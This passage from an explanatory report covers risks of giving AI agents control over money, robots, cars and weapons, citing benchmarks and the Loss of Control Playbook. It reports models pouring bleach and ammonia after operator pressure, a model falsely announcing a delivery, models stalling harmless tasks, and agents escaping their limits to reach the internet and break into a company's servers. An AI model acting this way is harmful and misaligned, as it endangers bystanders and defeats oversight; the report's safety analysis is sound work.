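Out of inertia, US bank customers keep money in checking accounts that pay about 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay 3.3% to 5%. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that AI agents could automatically move this money to higher-paying accounts, reducing the cheap deposits that banks use to fund loans. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

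Suppose a bank has a million customers, each with $5,000 in a checking account that pays 0.1% interest. Moving the money to an account that pays 3.3% would earn each customer an extra $160 a year, which many wouldn't bother to collect. But if a fifth of them had AI agents instructed to move idle cash when another account pays at least three percentage points more, one change in interest rates could take $1 billion out of the bank in a day. If the same customers moved their money at different times over a year, the bank would lose about $4 million each working day and have time to raise its own rates or find other funding.

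People have moved large amounts of money to get better rates without using AI agents. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* reports that users had shifted $268 billion of idle cash into Yu'e Bao, a Chinese money-market fund, by 2017. Convenient software can therefore overcome inertia, and customers benefit when they earn more interest. But this example doesn't show that the money would leave all at once. A sudden withdrawal threatens a bank's stability more than a gradual one, and it would require many agents to have similar instructions and permission to make transfers.

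Roberts considers what might happen to share prices if trading agents conferred and bought or sold an asset together. Agents could also move together without conferring, because those that share a model may make similar choices. In the demonstration Roberts saw, customers chose among only three models and could set an agent to check the market every morning.

A small amount of similarity matters a great deal when there are many agents. Suppose that *N* agents each buy or sell $200 of one share, with equal probability, and that the correlation between any two agents' choices is *ρ*. The typical imbalance between buying and selling (its standard deviation) is

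$200 × √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*)

For 150,000 agents this gives

| Correlation between any two agents | Typical imbalance |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | About $77,000 |
| 0.01 | About $3 million |
| 1 (identical) | $30 million |

With a correlation of 0.01, the typical imbalance is nearly 40 times as large as with independent agents. Whether $3 million would move the price depends on how heavily the share is traded. The actual value of *ρ* is unknown. Customers give their agents different goals and amounts of money, which should lower it, but a strategy that many people copy would raise it.

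If that happened, Robinhood could suspend its agent accounts, much as Knight Capital could have switched off its router. A bank whose customers had given agents their passwords would first have to work out which withdrawals the agents had made.

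## Giving AI systems control of machines and weapons

A bank can sometimes recover a payment that an AI agent should not have made, but nobody can undo a robot arm's movement after it has broken someone's wrist. Machines do have an advantage over accounts, because their makers can build in limits on speed and force that work whatever commands an AI model sends.

### From a command to a motor

Suppose the grower buys a robot arm to move seed trays and tells a language model to put tray six on the bottom shelf.

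| Stage | What it does | Limits that can act here |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Looks at a camera image and requests a skill, such as picking up tray six | Training to refuse dangerous requests |
| Motion planner | Calculates a path for the joints around the obstacles it knows about | Forbidden zones; a maximum speed |
| Low-level controller | Compares each joint's position with the path many times a second and adjusts the motor's current | Caps on speed and on current, which limits force |
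| Motor | Turns the joint | Mechanical end stops; an emergency stop that cuts the power |

Only the limit in the first row depends on the language model's judgement. In many newer robots, a second AI model does some or all of the planner's work. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that talks to people, plans the steps and watches video to check progress, but leaves movement to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into motor control. The latest version can control a whole humanoid robot, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026).

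Engineers can also put checks between the model and the machine. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) presents robot-testing software with "guards" that review each action before the robot moves. If a model's command would open a gripper wider than it can go, one guard reduces the command to the maximum. Another limits how far the robot can move in a single action, and any guard can abort the trial. The paper cites another team's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in which unsafe actions damaged the robot and eventually stopped the evaluation.

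A model can exceed a speed limit that is written only in its instructions. A limit set in a guard holds as long as the model cannot change the guard's software, and one set in the motor's own controller can hold even if the main computer fails. Hansen and Xu report that their reasoning model stops a humanoid when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear. This is useful, but it works only if the model detects the person. A pressure mat wired to the power supply would stop the robot even if the model failed to do so.

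Stopping a machine by cutting its power is not always safe. A robot arm with brakes will hold its position, but a humanoid robot may fall over and a drone will drop.

### When harm comes faster than review

How much time people have to step in depends on the machine's speed. The distance it covers before it stops is

speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

If a person takes one second to react and the robot then slows by 2 metres per second every second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 1 metre while the person reacts and another 0.25 metres while braking, or 1.25 metres in total. At a quarter of that speed, it travels about 0.27 metres in total. The speed limit therefore softens collisions and also gives people time to prevent them.

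Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a near miss of this kind. A team of staff told a four-legged robot to walk forward at 1 metre per second for five seconds, without realising that another team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. The robot was following its program at a speed it could handle, so neither a refusal by the AI model nor an ordinary speed limit would have helped, though a sensor that detected the table might have.

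The people at that table had at least volunteered to work in a room with robots. A pedestrian or a visitor to the greenhouse hasn't agreed to be near one, and can't check what someone else has allowed the machine to do. Roboticists also can't undo an accident by restoring an earlier version, as programmers often can with a mistake in code. They can test robots in simulation, but a simulated spill or collision only approximates a real one.

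### What models can do with a robot

The runaway robot was part of an experiment on whether a language model helps people who know little about robotics. In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers into two teams of four, only one of which could use its Claude model. Each team had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude finished seven of eight tasks, and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long.

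Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude rejected the easiest method after reading incorrect claims online, and made so little progress that the organisers gave it a hint. However, it wrote its control program sooner than the team with Claude. Only two teams took part, on a single day, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

At that time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the work alone. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands, and the model did the rest.

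| | Time for the four tasks that both human teams finished |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It walked the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but did not correct its movements well enough when the ball rolled off course. The large gain in speed was therefore in getting unfamiliar hardware to respond, which used to require a patient expert. An AI system may now be able to use a machine that someone has simply plugged in.

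*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on more ordinary office tasks. Each model controlled a small wheeled robot with a camera and a map. The models had to find a delivery, work out which bag held butter, take it to someone and wait for that person to pick it up. Each model tried each of the six tasks five times. Three people also operated the robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

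The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for the people. No model ever noticed that the recipient had moved from the place marked on the map. Some failures showed a lack of skill, such as planning straight routes through walls. Others were closer to poor judgement. For example, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived, then left six seconds later, before anybody could have taken it.

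Bad intentions and poor execution need different remedies, as one accident shows. A model controlling a robot tried to warn people about some stairs by driving closer to photograph them, but it controlled the robot poorly and drove it over the edge. Its intention was sensible, so training it to care more about safety might only have made it more eager to take the photograph.

All the models in *Butter-Bench* date from 2025, and models have improved quickly since then. When Leet and colleagues tested models on four tasks with a two-armed robot, including stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen, GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But in The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, says that robots still learn much less efficiently than people, and he thinks true dexterity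 is far off.

An AI system can become more skilled without becoming safer. A robot might, for example, deliver a cup but knock over a lamp on the way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites simulated tests in which robot-control models succeeded at more than 90% of their tabletop tasks but behaved unsafely in 18–28% of attempts.

### Whether models recognise danger

Speed and force limits can reduce the harm from a collision, but they don't stop a robot from slowly and gently lowering a lithium battery into water. To prevent that, a person or an automated system has to identify the object and predict what will happen to it.

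Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 tests this knowledge. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team based most of the test on injury reports from about 100 US hospitals. They used AI models to turn the reports into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, and had people label the answers. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case, and the model has to identify the likely injury and judge whether a proposed action would prevent it. Another 164 images test whether the model can account for physical limits. For example, it might be told that its robot cannot lift more than 20 kg and asked to point to the objects the robot can lift.

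The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. They did worse with video, where GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27. In the images, models pointed to an object they should have avoided in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Giving the models more time to reason reduced the errors, but the delay is a problem for a robot that has to respond at once. The smaller, faster models that developers might run on the robot itself generally scored lower.

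Google released another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. According to Parada, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. Parada calls the new reasoning model Google's safest for robots, but the comparison comes from Google's own tests.

A model can also recognise danger in an exam and still fail to act on it when it controls a machine. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five unsafe instructions, including putting a can of compressed air on a burner and pouring ammonia and bleach into the same cup. The models refused 73% of these requests when a user asked for written instructions. They refused only 19% when they controlled the gripper of a simulated robot, and 18% of 612 trials with a real one.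 GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but did not refuse in any of its trials with the real robot.

The records of the real trials contain several kinds of failure.

| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The model did not recognise the object | Asked to stab "the thing that's not the bread", GPT-6 Sol never recognised a baby doll as a doll |
| It recognised the object but not the danger | Claude Fable 5.1 read the bleach and ammonia labels in 21 trials and still tried to pour in 18 of them |
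| It understood and went ahead | GPT-5.6 Sol identified the doll in three attempts and stabbed it |

A better camera might fix the first failure, but not the other two. Lack of information doesn't fully explain the difference, because when Sun and colleagues gave the simulated robot's model the same list of objects it had received in text, it still refused only 18% of the time. The doll is the weakest example, since stabbing a doll hurts nobody and a model could reasonably agree to it. The burner is a stronger example because in 174 trials where models complied, none mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models had cited those hazards in text.

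*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) later reached a different result for the best-known commercial models. It used eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction is harmless in itself but something in the scene makes it dangerous. For example, a colleague might ask the robot to put everything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, when one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is only for chemicals. Alt ran six models through 11,480 attempts, which ranged from a chat question about an imagined robot to full control of a simulated arm. The models always had access to the information that revealed the danger.

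Across all six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. Three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% throughout, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

In 73% of the unsafe attempts, the model had flagged the danger before acting. DeepSeek's model reasoned that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but decided to pour first and mention the gas in its report. When Claude Fable 5.2 controlled the robot, it followed the original instruction in 2 of 220 attempts and took the dangerous action in 54 more after the operator insisted. Across all six models, when a model first declined and the operator insisted, it went on to take the dangerous action in 10% of the chat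 attempts and 22% of the attempts where it controlled the robot. The models that gave way mostly did so after the operator's first reassurance, which contained no new information about the hazard.

The two OpenAI models never gave in, but when they controlled the robot they did not finish 20% and 28% of the harmless versions, often because they stopped to ask where to pour a harmless liquid. A grower might prefer an unfinished task to a release of chlorine gas, but would probably switch off a robot that left work unfinished every day.

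Sun and colleagues found a steep fall in refusals, while Alt found none in the commercial models, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Alt's tasks supplied the relevant record or label and let the model speak to the operator, which may have made caution easier. Alt also used some newer models and worked only in simulation, while Sun and colleagues used a single wording for each of five tasks. Whichever results are right, a model's good record in chat is poor evidence of how it will behave when it controls a robot arm.

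### Driverless cars

A driverless car can do far more physical damage than an office robot, but its assigned aim is narrow. It must carry a passenger to an address without hitting anything or breaking traffic law. Its developer also restricts it to an operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive, which might include certain mapped streets, speeds and kinds of weather. SAE International, an engineering body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At level 4, the car drives itself within its domain and brings itself to a safe state if something goes wrong, without relying on a person to take over.

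Restricting a self-driving car to a domain of particular streets and weather conditions makes testing manageable. Engineers only have to show that the car can handle those conditions, and it can reject a trip that would take it outside them. The work still takes years. The roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* notes that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. A household robot has no comparable domain, because what is in a kitchen keeps changing and can include knives, chemicals and children.

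Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel up to January 2025 with human driving on similar roads, and estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. This is good evidence that a narrow system can do a dangerous job well. It is little evidence about deaths, because American drivers cause roughly one death in every 80 million miles. The distance is also far too short to show that the cars meet Sifakis's standard of one failure in a hundred million hours, since driving 56.7 million miles at 20 miles an hour takes less than three million hours.

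A car can still cause harm inside its domain while doing what its designers intended. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over to the kerb as a safety manoeuvre, dragging her about six metres. No remote supervisor could have understood the scene and intervened in time. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

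Many cars with the same software can also fail at once and block enough traffic to delay an ambulance. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for remote confirmation that some waited at junctions and blocked traffic.

### Weapons that choose their targets

Weapons are meant to cause harm, so the main question in delegating control of them is who chooses the target. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting a target means deciding which person or object to attack, and engaging it means carrying out the attack.

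| Weapon | Who selects the target | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a gunner | The gunner | Semi-autonomous |
| A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | The weapon | Autonomous, with an operator supervising |
| A drone that searches an area and attacks any radar of a certain type | The weapon | Autonomous |

None of these weapons needs a language model or much agency. The drone may work just by matching a radio signal to a list.

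The US Department of Defense sets out its rules on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. A commander could exercise judgement when choosing the area, time and type of target, and then leave the weapon to find the individual targets.

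Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further instructions. These limits are somewhat like a car's operating domain, except that an enemy will deliberately try to create conditions the designers did not expect. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exceptions include supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

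The military case for giving a weapon control over its attacks is strongest when people are too slow to respond or cannot communicate with it. A crew may have only seconds to stop several missiles arriving together. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links that pilots use to steer drones, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is more likely to hit its target. Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons can keep soldiers out of danger and let one person operate more weapons, and that they will not shoot out of fear or revenge.

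The case against autonomous weapons is strongest when they target people in places with many civilians. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to spare anyone surrendering, and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. These judgements depend on context that a sensor may not capture. If a weapon gets one wrong, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible, because the commander did not choose the victim and the programmer did not start the attack. Copies of the same software could also repeat the mistake across a whole front before anybody noticed.

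Keeping a person involved does not remove these risks. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that some officers had spent about 20 seconds checking each person an AI system had marked as a target in Gaza. Israel's military disputed the account and said that analysts examine targets independently. If the officers' description is accurate, a person formally approved each target but may have added little scrutiny.

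A reasonable policy could therefore treat the ship's gun very differently from a weapon that hunts people. The gun attacks fast-moving objects over open water, it has very little time to do so, and its crew can switch it off. None of this applies to an automated search for individuals in a city.

No dedicated treaty makes this distinction binding. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. An expert group has worked on a draft that would prohibit weapons unable to comply with the laws of war and regulate others. The group decides by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. It was required to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with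 15 abstentions, for further talks in New York. Such resolutions do not bind states. The United States voted against the next one in late 2025.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed over who should set limits on the government's use of Claude. Anthropic's contract with the Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts should permit "any lawful use".

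Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might eventually be necessary for national defence, but that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to control them. The findings on robots give that argument some support, since a model that reads "bleach" and "ammonia" and still pours them is poorly suited to deciding who is a combatant. This evidence is indirect because a military would probably use specialised software for much of the work.

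The Pentagon argued that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military operations. This objection is serious because commanders need to know that a tool will work in an emergency, and voters can remove a government but not a supplier's chief executive. But the government could have bought from another supplier, which would have respected the company's right to refuse without giving it any control over policy.

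Instead, on 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Both decisions dealt with what the government could do to the company while the litigation continued, and neither settled whether a supplier's restrictions are wise.

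OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. It published a clause stating that the department would not use its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. What the clause prohibits depends on the policy, and Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that attack without a person's approval each time. OpenAI also said it would supply the models only through the cloud, so they could not run on the weapons themselves. That limit may constrain the military more than the clause does, at least for weapons that must work without a connection. It would not stop an officer from using a model in the cloud to list targets for weapons to attack.

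*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* proposes a way for military and intelligence users to choose such limits. They would test a model on questions that resemble its mission, work out what would happen if the model acted on each wrong answer, and remove its means or permission to take those actions. This can catch only the mistakes that appear in the test, and an enemy has a strong incentive to look for others.

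## Which to limit: access, independence or agency

A military can limit an AI model's access by removing the model's means of acting on its mistakes. It could instead limit the model's independence by having people supervise it, or limit agency by choosing a system with no aims of its own.

| Limit on | What somebody has to know | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | What each tool, account or machine makes possible | Useful work that the system can no longer do | The system gets round the limit, or people loosen it |
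| Independence | That an action is wrong, while there is still time to stop it | Staff time and delay | People approve without checking, or can't keep up |
| Agency | Whether aims direct the system, and which ones | Research, and work that people must do themselves | An unnoticed aim remains, or somebody puts the model in a loop |

### Limiting access

The grower can't inspect a model's aims but can easily check what a €500 card will buy. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, build on this difference in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They point out that researchers don't agree on which capabilities and propensities would let a system escape human control, or how much of each would be dangerous. They therefore propose limits on what surrounds the model: its deployment context, affordances and permissions.

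A system's deployment context is what people use it for and where they use it. A model that transcribes old documents for an army has a different context from one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm and complexity or lack of time would let the failure spread. They count critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as high-stakes. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

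Their questions for each part come down to these:

- **Deployment context:** Is it high-stakes? Could a failure spread to connected systems? Do the remaining risks outweigh the benefits?
- **Affordances:** Does the task need this one? What harmful actions would it make possible? Could the system talk somebody into granting more?
- **Permissions:** Is this the least the system needs? Is the benefit worth the loss of oversight? Could the system talk somebody into widening it?

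Stix and colleagues work through the example of an assistant that answers email. They remove its internet access, which it doesn't need to reply, and its permission to delete messages, since it can archive them instead. It can access files only in one folder that the user fills, and it can see when the user is busy but not why.

The grower could treat the open version of the greenhouse agent the same way. Suppose it can also use a web browser and the grower's email account.

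| Present access | What the task needs | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Open bank account | Buying routine supplies | A card with a €500 monthly limit that works at three suppliers |
| Full control of the heating | Setting the valves | A controller that rejects settings outside a safe range |
| Web browser | Current prices | Price lists from the three suppliers |
| The grower's email account | Sending and receiving orders | A separate address for orders |

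Stix and colleagues don't list greenhouses among their high-stakes contexts, but on a winter night a crop can freeze before anybody wakes up. The grower should also ask what happens if the agent stops working, and fit a simple thermostat to take over if it does. Stix and colleagues advise repeating the whole exercise whenever the risks change, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one.

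Stix and colleagues argue that malfunctions would still happen even if researchers solved misalignment, so limits on access would remain useful.

The method still requires a lot of knowledge about the tools. Stix and colleagues ask deployers to consider every action that an affordance could enable, which is possible for a valve but not for a general-purpose tool such as a web browser. Their email example also leaves out prompt injection, as they acknowledge. Removing internet access wouldn't prevent it, because strangers can put instructions in the emails.

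Stix and colleagues raise the main objections to their own framework. The first is that limits make a system less useful. Suppose that once in ten years a pump fails on a freezing night, a new one costs €900, and the grower doesn't answer the phone. If the €500 cap then costs the grower a crop worth €20,000, the average cost is

€20,000 ÷ 10 = €2,000 a year

Removing the cap would put the whole account at risk all year. A better rule would let the agent spend up to €1,500 with one repair firm in an emergency, although the grower has to anticipate the emergency. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* likewise recommends cutting access while leaving the correct action possible.

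The second objection is that competition will weaken the limits. As systems improve, companies and governments will gain more by giving them broad access in important settings. Stix and colleagues expect this to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a disaster as soon as something goes wrong. They think a disaster would then probably follow eventually, because each change to the system or its surroundings brings another chance of failure.

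That conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. With a constant 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If better safeguards halved the yearly chance every year, the total chance would stay below 2% no matter how long people waited. Stix and colleagues give good reasons to expect continuing pressure for more access, but they don't show that safeguards will fail to improve as quickly.

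The third objection is that much more advanced systems might persuade people to grant them more access, or might get round their limits. Within eight months of the report's publication, OpenAI's agents got round their limits and reached the internet. Engineers therefore have to test a limit against an agent that is trying to get past it. A grower can't run such tests alone and has to rely on the bank and the maker of the valve controller.

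A grower also can't limit what other people's agents do. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: systems where one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms with agreed rules, and the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. An organisation's own controls cover less in each successive setting. If the greenhouse agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, the grower can cap the payment but can't inspect or restrict the supplier's agent.

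### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users give up control. It divides systems into five levels by how much of the program the model directs. The greenhouse examples are invented.

| Level | What the model controls | Greenhouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | The program displays the model's advice |
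| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | The model chooses between the frost routine and the normal one |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what details | The model chooses a valve and a setting |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | The model keeps adjusting valves and ordering supplies |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | The model writes its own heating program and starts it |

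Mitchell and colleagues object to the last level. At the first four levels, developers control the code a system can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the last level, an agent can write and run new code, which can create security breaches its developers did not foresee. Actions that look safe individually can also cause harm in combination. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later, partly by running code on its servers.

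The scale is a poor guide to independence as this report defines it. The open greenhouse agent may run for months with nobody watching, but if it uses fixed tools, it ranks only as a multi-step agent. A programming agent that writes a ten-line script reaches the top level even if a person reads every line before the script runs. Mitchell and colleagues' written definition is narrower than their table because it covers only systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, an agent confined to an isolated test computer may not be fully autonomous, so the proposed ban is partly a limit on access.

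Their evidence is a set of published claims about AI agents, sorted under 14 values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit, but they also write that agents become more helpful at each higher level because the agents need less guidance. Their case is therefore stronger as a claim that the added risks outweigh the added help.

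They also cite a false alarm from 1980, when US computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People averted a disaster by comparing warning systems. This is a good argument for human control when people have information from outside the faulty system. It is a much weaker argument for a rule that somebody must click "approve" after reading only what the agent has written. Human control also doesn't help much when people have as little time as the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet.

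Mitchell and colleagues describe supporters of full autonomy as hoping it would teach us about human intelligence or compensate for human error. Some supporters expect that artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities, would be autonomous by nature and could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. For instance, it could design a better crop variety and let people decide whether to plant it.

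*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) offers a more moderate reply. It accepts that agents could spread fraud, collude or cause chains of failures, but it defends agents that stay within a scope their user has set, prove their identity and have a legal duty to serve that user's interests. It argues that the choice is now between letting such agents work across the web and letting large platforms shut them out. Much of this is compatible with Mitchell and colleagues' position, since they accept agents that remain under some human control. However, it is unclear whether an agent will stay within its set scope once it can write its own code.

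*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that full autonomy is premature and that systems in which people and agents work together should come first. This position requires some test of when agents are ready for full autonomy. A long record of success under supervision would not be enough, because it doesn't show how they behave unsupervised.

### Legal rules on oversight

The European Union's AI Act decides which systems need human oversight mainly by their use. Its Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including certain systems for hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

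- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

The Act requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. The strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it, though some police and border work is exempt.

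None of this applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for listed uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

A system that only advises a bank on loans can therefore fall under Article 14, while a greenhouse agent that buys fertiliser day and night probably doesn't. This scope makes sense if the aim is to protect people from serious decisions, but it leaves out many agents that act without supervision. The duty also depends on people overseeing AI well, and IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who warns that they don't always judge its decisions well, partly because they can't always see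 how a model reached its result.

Singapore has written guidance specifically for agents. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), the framework that its media and technology regulator published in January asks organisations to:

- assess the risks and set bounds on them before deployment
- make people meaningfully accountable
- put technical controls and procedures in place
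- enable users to act responsibly

The framework also applies when an organisation uses an agent that somebody else built. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records that the regulator updated the framework in May. The framework's first recommendation is mainly about access, so a grower in Singapore who followed it would set the card limit before considering who should watch the agent.

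### Tool AI

Another approach is to build systems that only give answers. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky contrasted two kinds of program, agents and tools. Both calculate which action would best achieve some goal, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely results and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that displays a good route, which the driver is free to ignore.

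In the terms used here, Karnofsky's tool has less access and independence than the agent, but it may search just as thoroughly for ways to reach a goal. The protection comes from the person who reads the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied later that year that this protection weakens as plans become harder to understand. Nobody can check a complicated plan from a summary the way a driver can check a route against a map. To write a good summary, the program would also have to identify which of the plan's countless effects people care about.

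Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argued in the 2016 essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" that agents will outcompete tools. One reason is economic. A tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive, so its owner gains by letting it act directly. The other reason is that a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and what to calculate next should learn more than one that passively receives examples.

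Google's data centres illustrate the economic part. The company first used an AI system to recommend cooling settings to its operators. By 2018 it was letting a newer system apply them directly, partly because carrying out the recommendations took operators too much effort. Google kept a separate check that each setting was within safe limits, and operators could take back control at any time. The company thus supervised the system less and relied more on limiting its access.

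The evidence for the learning part is mixed. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting text that people had written, which involves no choice of actions. But Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to training in which models use tools and receive rewards for results that a program can check. This training works especially well for software, where errors show up quickly, and less well for long-range planning and for law, where a qualified person has to judge the result.

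Gwern's argument predicts what people will build, so it doesn't show that tools are unsafe or useless. A regulator could change what people build by applying the same limit to every competitor. A hospital might also accept a slower system if it valued a doctor's judgement more than the time saved.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Its training would not reward it for pleasing people or imitating them. It would treat a written statement as evidence that someone made a claim, which may be false.

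The system would give probabilities that took its uncertainty about the theories into account. This matters for one of its proposed uses, which is to check the actions of an ordinary AI agent. Suppose the greenhouse agent asks to turn off the boiler for an hour to save fuel. The checker gives an 80% probability to the theory that the thermometer is accurate, in which case the risk to the plants is 1%. It gives 20% to the theory that the thermometer reads too high, in which case the risk is 30%. The total risk is

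0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%

If the grower accepts a risk of no more than 5%, the checker blocks the action. A checker that used only the most likely theory would have calculated a risk of 1% and allowed it.

This design would help with the aims that are hardest to detect, those a system acquires in training without anyone intending it. A checker with no stake in the outcome would have no reason to let a dangerous action through. But people would still have to define harm and choose the threshold, and the checker would have to consider the right theories. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't report tests of a complete system. Bengio started a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop the design.

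### When people act on the answers

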